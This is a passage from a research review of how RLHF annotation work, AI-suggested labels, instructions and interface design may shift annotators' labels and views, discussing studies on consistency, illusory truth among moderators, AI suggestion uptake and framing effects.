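They also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and measured how often two sessions' models predicted the same choice of patient. Models of the same person matched on 80% of all possible pairs of patients. For a simulated person who always applied the same rule, the figure was 89%, because models fitted to single sessions are noisy. Real people were therefore 9 points less consistent than the simulated person, not the 20 points that separate them from perfect agreement. Models of different people matched on 73% of pairs, but this isn't directly comparable with the 80%, because those models used all of each person's sessions and were less noisy.

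We therefore can't count every changed label as a changed preference. The direction of the changes is more informative. Suppose that 20 out of 100 labels differ between March and September. If 10 have moved from A to B and 10 from B to A, annotators choose A as often as before. If 18 have moved from A to B and only 2 the other way, something has probably influenced the annotators' choices. But inconsistency can also favor one direction, as Ghafouri and colleagues found in two RLHF data sets, so a researcher also needs to know how labels shift among people who haven't been doing annotation work.

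### Simpler rules, clearer standards and learned guidelines

A larger kidney study found signs of a gradual change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions of 60 choices, with up to three days between sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also estimated how much each person relied on each of eight facts about the patients, such as years on the waiting list or past violent crimes. The 196 people with the most consistent answers to the repeated pairs relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on.

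Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. These people may have tired of the task and considered only the facts that mattered most to them, to save effort. Or they may have started without a settled view and formed one by making choices. The breaks between sessions make simple tiredness less likely, but people can still be bored when they return. Choices alone can't show which explanation is right, because someone who ignores past crimes to save time and someone who has decided that they shouldn't count will choose the same patients. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

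Another 153 people were inconsistent both in their answers and in the models fitted to each session. Keswani and colleagues report that these participants gave the eight facts increasingly different weights over time. However, their measure adds up the squared changes from one session to the next, so it can only rise, even if the weights vary at random. The models' predictions are better evidence. For this group, models trained on one session became less accurate as more questions went by in three of four tests, as we would expect if people's rules were really changing. Attrition limits both findings. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, only a third completed three sessions, and those who stayed may have taken the task more seriously or found it easier.

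Panel conditioning is survey researchers' term for changes in people's answers caused by earlier surveys. A question may make people think about a subject for the first time. People may also learn that a "yes" brings six more questions and start saying "no". An annotator who learns that marking an answer as unsafe opens a long form might likewise mark fewer answers as unsafe, even if her opinion of them hasn't changed. To measure conditioning, researchers compare people who have answered before with newcomers who answer the same questions on the same date. Neither kidney study included newcomers in the later sessions, so neither can show how much of the change came from answering the earlier questions.

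Judging can also make a person's standards clearer. In 2024, the computer scientist Shreya Shankar and colleagues described "criteria drift" in a small study of practitioners grading language model outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade, but they worked out some of them only by grading. Suppose the care-home annotator has read thirty answers when she notices that a few suggest a handrail or a daily visit. She starts to mark down answers that offer only a choice between the father's freedom and his safety. She cares about both as much as before, but she now expects more from a good answer, so her early and late labels reflect different standards.

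Annotators also learn, as part of the job, what the people running the project want. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI prepared annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and said openly that "we are aligning to our preferences". If an annotator's labels come to match the researchers' views after a few weeks, the training has worked, but we can learn little from her labels about whether her own views have changed. To find out, someone would have to ask her which answer she would want for her father, and make clear that no reviewer will see her reply.

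OpenAI also chose annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with 75% as a rough minimum. If a project keeps selecting people this way, its labels can shift over time even if no annotator's views change. For example, 60 of 100 annotators might pick answers like A 80% of the time, while the other 40 pick them 40% of the time, for an overall rate of 64%. If the project's managers prefer A and the 40 gradually leave or lose their jobs, the rate rises to 80%. A chart of the monthly labels would look as though the work had changed people's views. Researchers can avoid this mistake by following the same people throughout, including those who leave.

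### Repeated opinions and repeated falsehoods

Besides learning what others want, annotators may become more convinced of what they already think. In 1992, the psychologists James Downing, Charles Judd and Markus Brauer reported that people who repeatedly expressed an attitude became more extreme in expressing it. An annotator seldom judges the same pair many times, but she may express the same view about autonomy in hundreds of different pairs. If this strengthened her view, a gap of 0.5 between two answers might grow to 1, and she would pick A 73% of the time instead of 62%. Her labels would exaggerate how strongly she felt at the start but still put the answers in the right order, so this is a milder problem than changing which answer she prefers. It also arises only if her labels express her own attitude, and they may not if she is applying someone else's guidelines.

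People tend to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before, even if they express no opinion about it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. It could affect content moderators, who see a great deal of misinformation while reviewing posts for technology companies. Former moderators have told journalists that the work gradually made them doubt aspects of the Holocaust, or doubt that 9/11 was a terrorist attack. These moderators had done the job for a long time, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much it contributed to their doubts.

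Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested the effect on employees of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, in India and the Philippines. During their working day, 199 moderators rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After an unrelated task, they judged the accuracy of the same 16 headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. The difference is 3.2 percentage points, which Lin and colleagues describe as a rise of 7.1% because they measure it relative to the rate for new headlines. The increase was about the same for true and false headlines.

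In a second experiment, 239 moderators rated the headlines when they first saw them, some for accuracy and others for interest. False headlines again seemed more accurate the second time to those who had rated interest, but not to those who had rated accuracy. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in surveys of 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines.

They conclude that thinking about accuracy protects people from the effect, but consistency may explain part of the result. Someone who has just marked a headline as false may remember doing so and mark it as false again, even if its familiarity would otherwise have changed her answer. A test some weeks later, when people had forgotten their first ratings, would help to separate the two explanations and show whether the small increase in belief lasts.

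General warnings seem to help less than asking people to judge. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found an effect of g = 0.34 (a measure very similar to Cohen's d) when researchers had warned participants before the first reading that some statements might be false, and 0.44 when they had not. The difference was not statistically significant. A line in the guidelines saying AI answers may contain errors is therefore a poor substitute for asking annotators whether a particular answer is true.

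Many annotation tasks include no such question. An annotator picking the warmer of two replies may read a false claim about dementia in both without judging whether it is true, much as the moderators rated headlines for interest. If several answers in her batch repeat the claim, she may come to believe it and then prefer answers that include it. Her values would not have changed, since she would still want answers to be true, but her later labels would reward a falsehood. The belief could also affect her decisions about her own parents.

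### Following annotators over time

Strain is another possible cause of shared changes in labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators who work for long periods under stressful or distressing conditions may start to reward different answers. They let each answer's score in the Bradley–Terry formula depend on the annotator's state, so the reward model learns from an average over those states. Suppose rested annotators prefer a thorough answer to a soothing one by 1 point, and strained annotators prefer the soothing one by the same margin. If strained annotators give 30% of the labels, the thorough answer wins about 59% of the time (0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 27%), and the fitted gap falls from 1 point to about 0.37. Hiring more annotators won't correct this if they all work under the same conditions.

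Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis. They point out that most public evidence about psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content or moderate posts, and much less comes from people who rank AI answers. The same workers may do both jobs, so strain from one could affect their judgements in the other. Even then, if a worker's preference for soothing answers disappeared after a week's holiday, the strain would have changed their ratings but not their values.

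Public data sets are poorly suited to testing this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that they often include timestamps but don't reliably identify annotators. They also usually lack information about workload, breaks or what else a person has read. Without identifiers, researchers can't tell whether the same person labelled differently in March and September. Studies that measured RLHF annotators' values before and after months of work would be much more informative, but they are hard to find. The bargaining studies involved brief games, the kidney studies lasted about two weeks, and Lin and colleagues tested moderators within a single session.

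A company could run the missing study during its ordinary work by randomly assigning new annotators to one of two projects. The guidelines would favour leaving decisions to the user in one project and protecting the user from harm in the other. Before starting and a month after finishing, both groups would judge new cases from neither project, say which answer they would want for their own family, and fill in a questionnaire about autonomy. Practice, fatigue and ordinary variation should affect the two groups about equally, so a lasting difference between them would have to come from what they had spent months rewarding, provided that the researchers also tested the people who quit. The researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference (d = 0.2).

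## Labels suggested by an AI

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so some projects use a model for part of it. An **AI-suggested label** is a model's proposed judgement, which the annotator sees before or while she decides. The note recommending answer B in the care-home case is an example.

In pre-annotation, a model labels the data and people then check its work. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify remarks from tutoring sessions. Two people confirmed or replaced every label, and the corrected labels served as the gold standard, or ground truth. A model can also criticise the answers and let the annotator judge them. In 2024 OpenAI described CriticGPT, a model that points out mistakes in ChatGPT's code to the people reviewing it. Annotators who have to justify their labels may also see autocomplete suggestions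 for finishing their sentences.

Some annotators consult a chatbot without permission, and some contractors have lost their jobs for doing so. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for paid online research, said they used language models for open-ended questions. Researchers can block copying and pasting or display their questions as images, but this reduces the practice without stopping it. These suggestions are also the hardest kind to study, because only the annotator knows what the chatbot recommended.

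### Why a suggestion moves everyone the same way

Suppose that choosing between two answers moves an annotator's gap by 0.2 points towards the one she picks. If 50 of 100 annotators pick A and 50 pick B, the shifts cancel out and the average gap stays the same. If 73 pick A, the average moves towards A, but only by

0.73 × 0.2 − 0.27 × 0.2 ≈ 0.09

Now suppose that all 100 people see a note recommending B, and that the note also moves each of them by 0.2 points, towards B. The average moves by the full 0.2 points, even if most of them preferred A. Unlike choosing, which exaggerates existing differences, a suggestion can pull a whole group towards an opinion that few of its members held.

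This also makes agreement between annotators, a common check on label quality, less useful. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) points out that agreement can overstate quality when several annotators have seen the same suggestion. It cites earlier research in which unaided annotators made fairly random errors, while people correcting a model's labels made more systematic ones. Random errors partly cancel out when developers pool labels, but shared errors remain, and a reward model will learn them.

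Suggestions that favour caution in one pair and directness in the next may roughly cancel out, as with an annotator's own choices. The risk is greater if the model consistently favours one kind of response, because it then pushes every annotator in the same direction across many pairs.

### How often annotators adopt suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested AI-suggested labels on a task with no single right answer. Their main data were 200 quotes from small group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for the themes in these conversations, such as "mistrust or skepticism" and "getting back to normal". Five online workers read each quote and applied any labels they thought fit. Some worked without suggestions. Others saw a list of labels GPT-4 suggested, with or without a statement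 that the list came from an AI, or saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the form. Another group saw suggestions from Llama, an open model made by Meta.

| Annotators who had to apply a label | Unaided, compared with GPT-4's labels | Shown GPT-4's labels | Shown Llama's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

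The percentages are the share of GPT-4's labels that annotators also applied, and the ranges cover the different ways of presenting those labels. A majority of annotators agreed with fewer than half of the labels when working unaided, but with more than four fifths after seeing them. The five annotators were most often unanimous when the labels were already highlighted.

The annotators spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quote with GPT-4's help and 54 seconds without it, although those with help also had to rate the suggestions. They got about 12% of the basic comprehension questions wrong, with no significant difference between the groups, so they were not simply rushing. In the main experiment, people who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the community better.

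The suggestions changed what a reader would conclude about the conversations. Unaided annotators found only 4 of the 200 quotes in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, making this the rarest of the motives that came from within the person. Annotators working with GPT-4's list found 19 such quotes, which tied it for second most common among those motives.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues scored its labels with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the labels in the ground truth and adds few others, and is 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 when the ground truth was the majority view of people who labeled unaided, and 0.79 when it was the majority view of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the improvement came entirely from the change in the human labels. Llama's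 score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. If developers have people check a model's labels and then test that model against the results, they are partly measuring how persuasive the model was.

We can tell only that the answers changed, because each annotator worked under one condition and nobody labelled the quotes again after the suggestions were removed. The people who found data-driven decisions in 19 quotes may have come to see the conversations differently, or they may have accepted a plausible label because it was there.

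Beck and colleagues used a task with right answers, which makes uncritical acceptance easier to identify. They had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the correct one. Participants accepted more wrong figures when flagging them meant extra work, and paying a bonus for good performance made no consistent difference. Attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted performance better than age or other demographic traits, with sceptics catching more errors than enthusiasts. The researchers could not assign people to be sceptical, though, so sceptics may simply be more careful workers.

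An annotation form can make disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing, much as a long follow-up form can discourage people from marking answers as unsafe. If people agree with the AI only because disagreeing is more work, their labels should return to normal once both options take the same effort.

### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, removed the AI's suggestions partway through the task. Participants looked at squares of dark and light cells, supposedly tissue samples, and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. For half of the participants, samples with more dark cells were positive and those with more light cells were negative. The rule was reversed for the rest. Until the suggestions were removed, a fictitious AI recommended a diagnosis for each sample. It was right about every kind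 of sample except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always got wrong.

In the second experiment, 100 people classified 60 samples with the AI's advice and then 25 without it, while 99 others worked alone throughout. The people who had advice got 35% of the 40/60 samples wrong while they had it and 18% wrong afterward. Those who worked alone got 6% wrong in the first phase and 5% in the second. In a third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when the advice stopped.

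Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have needed time to start looking carefully again after relying on the AI, or they may have learned its mistake as if it were a rule. Answers to some new samples in the unaided phase favour the second explanation. These samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, and the instructions gave no answer for them. In the second experiment, people who had worked with the AI sorted 58% of them in the direction of its error, compared with 43% for people who had not. In the third, the figures were 74% and 53%. Inattention might explain random answers, but it doesn't explain why people leaned towards the AI's error.

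Participants kept making the mistake after the suggestions stopped, including on new items, so more than their answers had changed. This was not a change in their preferences or values, though, because they were judging a fact. Both the assisted and unaided phases took place in one session, and nobody tested the participants again later, although Vicente and Matute write of an influence "in the long term".

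In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels speakers' traits from what they say, annotators judged each item before seeing the AI's suggestion, so that their first judgements would remain independent. This protects each judgement from the suggestion for the same item, but not from the suggestions for earlier items.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that earlier suggestions do matter. They showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but the first 50 participants called 53% of the sets sad. A neural network trained on these answers called 65% of new sets sad. The network exaggerated the small human bias, apparently because the human answers were inconsistent. When they trained it on random answers,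 53% of which were "sad", it called every set sad.

A new group of 50 people then worked with this network. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Working alone at the start, they had called 49.9% of the sets sad. With the network, their first answers were "sad" for 50.7% of the sets in the first block and 61.4% in the last. They could not have been copying the network's answer for each set, because they had not yet seen it.

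People who saw another person's answers instead of the network's showed no such drift. They changed their answer 11% of the time when the other person's differed, compared with 33% of the time for people who saw a different answer from the network. The network was more biased than the human partners, but participants' beliefs about the source also had an effect. In a further group who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, "sad" answers rose to only 55.3%.

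A last experiment used Stable Diffusion, a system that generates images from text. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six photographs of real people, looked briefly at some of the generated images, and then repeated the first task. They chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% after. Among people who looked at abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28% to 27%.

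The generated images were no longer on the screen in that final stage, so this change, too, lasted after its cause was gone. But the change was in what people thought financial managers look like, not in whom they wanted to have the job. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long any of their effects last. The face experiment is the most relevant to an annotator who sees the AI's verdict after each of her own. Her recorded labels could drift towards the AI's verdicts even though she labels each item before seeing the AI's verdict on it.

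### Opinions written with an AI's help

Experiments on writing test something closer to values. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant set up to argue one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The posts alone would show only that answers changed, since someone in a hurry may accept a sentence they don't believe, but the survey shows that some of the influence remained when people answered without the assistant.

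Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on more than 2,500 people, published in 2026. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from an AI that favoured one side. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the suggestions moved people's attitudes towards the AI's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale.

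In the experiments where students wrote essays against their own opinion, they became slightly more favourable to the proposal they had argued for. People who accept an AI's sentences also end up arguing for its position, so they might have persuaded themselves in the same way. But PsyPost also reports a shift among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the suggestions therefore seems to have been enough to change opinions, even among people who had chosen not to use them and whom we would expect to be the least open to the AI's view.

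Most participants did not think the suggestions were biased or notice that their own views had changed, according to Scientific American. The researchers warned some participants before they wrote and others afterwards, but Naaman said that "nothing helped".

Warnings worked better in the tissue experiments. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told some participants that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Warned participants got about 17% of the critical samples wrong while the AI was on and 14% after it was off, compared with about 30% and 28% for unwarned participants. The warning did not significantly change how people sorted the samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In a further experiment, warned participants still made more errors than people who had never had the AI's help.

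After a warning, someone who distrusts a diagnosis can check it by looking at the cells again, but there is nothing comparable to check a sentence about the death penalty against. The samples with equal numbers of cells also gave people nothing to check against, and the warning had no clear effect there either. A notice on the annotation page saying that the AI may be wrong might therefore help an annotator to catch a false date, but do little for her when she judges the care-home answers.

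Among the experiments with AI suggestions, these provide the best evidence that suggestions can change more than the answers people give, because they covered moral and political questions and measured attitudes without the suggestions on the screen. They still don't establish that a preference or value changed, because the surveys came soon after the writing and asked only about the same topic. They asked about the death penalty, for example, but not about prison sentences or parole.

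### Persuasion or information

Annotators may also change their labels because the AI's suggestion points to something they missed. In the *WhoSaidIt* project, people looking for evidence that a speaker was vegetarian overlooked an Italian speaker's remark, "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which the model found. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, unaided annotators had to keep 20 labels in mind, so they may also have overlooked some of the 19 quotes about data.

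On some tasks, crowd workers might well produce better labels by adopting a language model's suggestions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with human annotators about as well as those annotators agreed with each other, and better than a separate group of 165 American crowd workers did. But models agreed with people less on tasks where people disagreed among themselves. People often disagree on value-laden questions, so a model's agreement with people on other tasks is a weaker reason to trust its suggestions on these questions.

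Agreement between models doesn't help much either. Schroeder and colleagues found that Llama's labels matched GPT-4's (an F1 of 0.62) better than either model's labels matched those of unaided people. The two models may have labeled the quotes more carefully than the crowd did, but they may also share an interpretation that the community workers who wrote the labels would have rejected.

Glickman and Sharot's results show why this is hard to settle. In another of their experiments, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, then saw an algorithm's estimate. People's own estimates improved when the algorithm was accurate and drifted upwards when it overestimated by about 25 points. The two algorithms had equally large effects, although participants believed that the accurate one had influenced them more. As Glickman and Sharot point out, it can be rational for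 people to learn from an AI they believe is better at the task. The researchers could call one effect an improvement and the other a bias only because they knew the true percentage, and the care-home question has no such figure to check answers against.

Information can improve a judgement about values. If a critique points out that answer B misstates the law on refusing care, and the annotator marks B down for that error, she has a good reason to change her label and would probably be glad to know about the mistake. But if she marks B down because the AI prefers A, her label mostly repeats the AI's opinion.

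To separate the effect of the information from the effect of the recommendation, researchers would have to keep the information the same and vary only the recommendation. They could have one group of annotators judge a pair of answers without help and give three other groups the same short list of facts and arguments about the pair. Of those three, one would see only the list, one would also see that the AI recommends A, and one would also see that it recommends B. Suppose that 50% of people choose B unaided, 60% after reading only the list, 75% when the AI also recommends B, and 45% when it also recommends A. Then the information raises the share choosing B by 10 points, and switching the recommendation from A to B raises it by 30.

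An AI's recommendation may give an annotator useful information, since the AI may know more than she does. Researchers can separate this effect from other kinds of influence by telling some annotators that a coin toss decided which answer to recommend. A recommendation chosen this way gives no information about the answers, so any influence it still has can't come from what annotators learned from it.

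Williams-Ceci and colleagues compared AI suggestions that appeared while people were writing with the same arguments shown as a fixed list. According to PsyPost, the suggestions changed attitudes more. If people had changed their minds only because of what the arguments said, both formats should have worked about equally well. But people may have skimmed the list, whereas the suggestions kept appearing in the sentence they were trying to write. Testing how much each group remembered would help rule that out.

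Researchers could also use an annotator's later labels to tell whether the AI informed or persuaded her. If she learned a fact about the law, her labels on new pairs should change only where the law matters. If she adopted the AI's preference for caution, they should also change on pairs where the fact is irrelevant, such as those about holidays or job offers.

Any such follow-up also needs a comparison group that never saw a suggestion, because people's choices can change without one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, with no suggestions and without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons.

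## Wording, instructions and interface design

The questions annotators are asked, the instructions they get beforehand and the layout of the answers on the screen can all affect their labels, even if they never see an AI's opinion. For example, an annotator might choose one care-home answer when asked which is more helpful and the other when asked which is more respectful, without changing her mind about either.

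### Two ways to judge an unfinished route

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a driving game. Participants learned how to steer a van across a grid to make a delivery, and how many points each move, coin and obstacle was worth. They then compared pairs of short routes, most of them three moves long. Researchers usually have to infer a reward function from people's labels, but these researchers had set it themselves, so they could see how people turned the same values into different choices.

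A three-move route often ends before the van arrives, which leaves two sensible ways to judge it. One is to add up the points so far, which researchers call the **partial return**. The other is to work out how many points the moves have wasted compared with perfect driving, which they call the **regret**:

regret = best possible final score at the start − best final score still possible after the route

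Suppose the van starts five moves from its destination. Each move costs 1 point, each coin adds 1 point once, and arriving adds 50. One route goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, while the other goes three moves straight towards the destination. Perfect driving would earn 50 − 5 = 45 points.

| | Coin route | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Points so far (partial return) | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
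| Moves still needed | 8 | 2 |
| Best final score still possible | −1 − 8 + 50 = 41 | −3 − 2 + 50 = 45 |
| Regret | 45 − 41 = 4 | 45 − 45 = 0 |

The coin route is 2 points better on partial return, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives someone who judges by partial return an 88% chance of picking it. The route is 4 points worse on regret, so someone who judges by regret has about a 2% chance of picking it. Two people could therefore want the same things from the van and give opposite labels. Most algorithms assume that people judge by partial return, and a developer who makes that assumption about people who judge by regret will misread what they value.

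The distinction mostly disappears when annotators compare single replies, but it matters for longer interactions. An annotator comparing two half-finished conversations with the worried son could favour the one that has comforted him more so far, or the one more likely to end in a workable plan.

### Numbers, training and a new question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to judge in whichever way the algorithm assumes. They say they want to change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function.

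In the first of three studies, the researchers displayed each route's partial return or its regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of the two measures and corrected their choices on practice pairs. The final question also described the measure ("which path has the highest score so far?"), so this study tested training and new wording together. In the third, they changed only the question. A control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

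| What the researchers changed | People per group | Labels matching partial return | Labels matching regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| The question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In each cell, the first figure is for the control group and the second is for the group the researchers tried to influence. Only the question about decision-making had no detectable effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge by regret.

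The first study provides the strongest evidence, with shifts of 20 and 27 points in reasonably large groups. The other two provide much weaker evidence than their p-values suggest, because the tests treat every label as a separate observation although each person gave about fifty. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also removed many participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, including 33 of the 60 in the question study. In the training study they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned about regret, so the remaining participants in the two groups may have differed in more than their training.

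The effect of a new question is also hard to predict. In a follow-up with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They meant the question to favour a third measure, based on how the route turned out, but it significantly increased agreement with regret, which measures the quality of the decision regardless of luck.

Participants didn't have to agree with a rule to follow it. Those trained on partial return and those trained on regret both matched their rule about 75% of the time, but they differed in how often they agreed with it. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), the partial return group averaged 4.2 for the rule that the route with more points so far was better. The regret group averaged 6.3 for its own rule.

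In another follow-up, people learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged routes in a space game with different points. Training on partial return raised agreement with partial return from 60% to 86%, while training on regret made no difference. The partial-return rule therefore carried over to new items, which is one sign of a changed value. But people had only just learned the rule and were applying it to points the researchers had assigned, so they may not have come to care about anything new.

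Instructions can also change labels by changing what annotators believe about the AI. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver but could be disastrous for a clumsy one. In an experiment, priming people's beliefs about an AI's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. An annotator who has read that the assistant often gets the law wrong might similarly start to favour answers that recommend seeing a solicitor, even though her values haven't changed.

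### One greeting, three scores

People also answer the same question differently when nobody is trying to influence them. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in PRISM, a data set for which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and scored the replies. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello", a friendly offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference to report. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. A *measurement artifact* comes from a failure of the task, as when someone misreads the reply or the scale. A *genuine preference* reflects what the annotator values, even if she hasn't fully made up her mind.

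| Type | Example from PRISM | Scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
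| Genuine but unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | 1 | Use for training |

These 44 cases don't show how common each type is, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, because they included a case only if its scores differed by at least 15 points. They began with 136 such pairs, about 20% of the 683 they considered comparable. In more than half of the 136, the two replies were not identical, so an annotator could score them differently without being inconsistent. The 44 are the cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same.

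The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and they take this as a sign that their categories are meaningful. But one of their criteria was whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content, and they could not do so for greetings, so the result follows largely from the criterion.

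The way PRISM collected its scores suggests another explanation. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how people opened a conversation by scoring replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with the numbers hidden, and then continued with the model they had scored highest. Someone using the slider to rank the replies could put a plain greeting at the top when the other replies were clumsy and near the bottom when the other replies were warmer. Their scores would look erratic even if they always wanted the same kind of greeting.

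Inattention could also explain many of the cases. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies vary with wording and content, and that they remain among annotators who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear-cut items. A few careless people are therefore unlikely to account for all the inconsistencies. But careful people may still have brief lapses, which would also vary with content, since a greeting gives them little reason to concentrate. The four measurement artifacts show how hard it is to separate the types. When an annotator gave 47 to a reply that only repeated the question, the researchers concluded that the annotator had probably not read it. If the annotator had given a good greeting the same score through the same inattention, it would have counted as a non-attitude.

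### Two versions of the same request

Ghafouri and colleagues studied wording using PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers identified three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated one version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and the other version 0.

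| Pair of prompts | Average ratings | Differences over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

For the app, individuals often gave very different ratings to different wordings, but the average ratings hardly differed. This looks more like ordinary inconsistency than a framing effect. Nobody rated the same wording twice, so we don't know how much people's ratings would have varied without a change in wording.

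The reactor prompts are better evidence of a framing effect, because one version averaged 15 points higher, but a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The higher-rated version asked how to increase the reaction rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other asked how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Some people may reasonably have thought that the first described sabotage and the second described reckless management. Without this pair, the share of differences over 30 points falls to about 13%.

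Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who rated both versions of two PluriHarms pairs. Ratings shifted by an average of 17.7 points, but the effect was statistically significant for only one pair.

They found that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This analysis measures inconsistency differently, by how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild from serious privacy violations can score as inconsistent, even if they would give the same ratings next month.

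By this measure, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness and doesn't average out. But removing that half would raise the overall average by only about 6.5 points, because the average already includes the stricter half.

The 18.6% may also be too high. In simulations with panels of five annotators, 17 verdicts flipped when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% may include both sets of flips, in which case filtering out the inconsistent annotators flips about 11% of verdicts. Small panels can also change a close verdict by chance, so a fair test would compare this filter with removing a random half of the annotators.

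### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

The format of the task can matter as much as its wording. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people may choose one gamble over another yet put a higher price on the one they rejected. An annotator might likewise score answer B higher than answer A when she rates each alone, but pick A when she sees them together.

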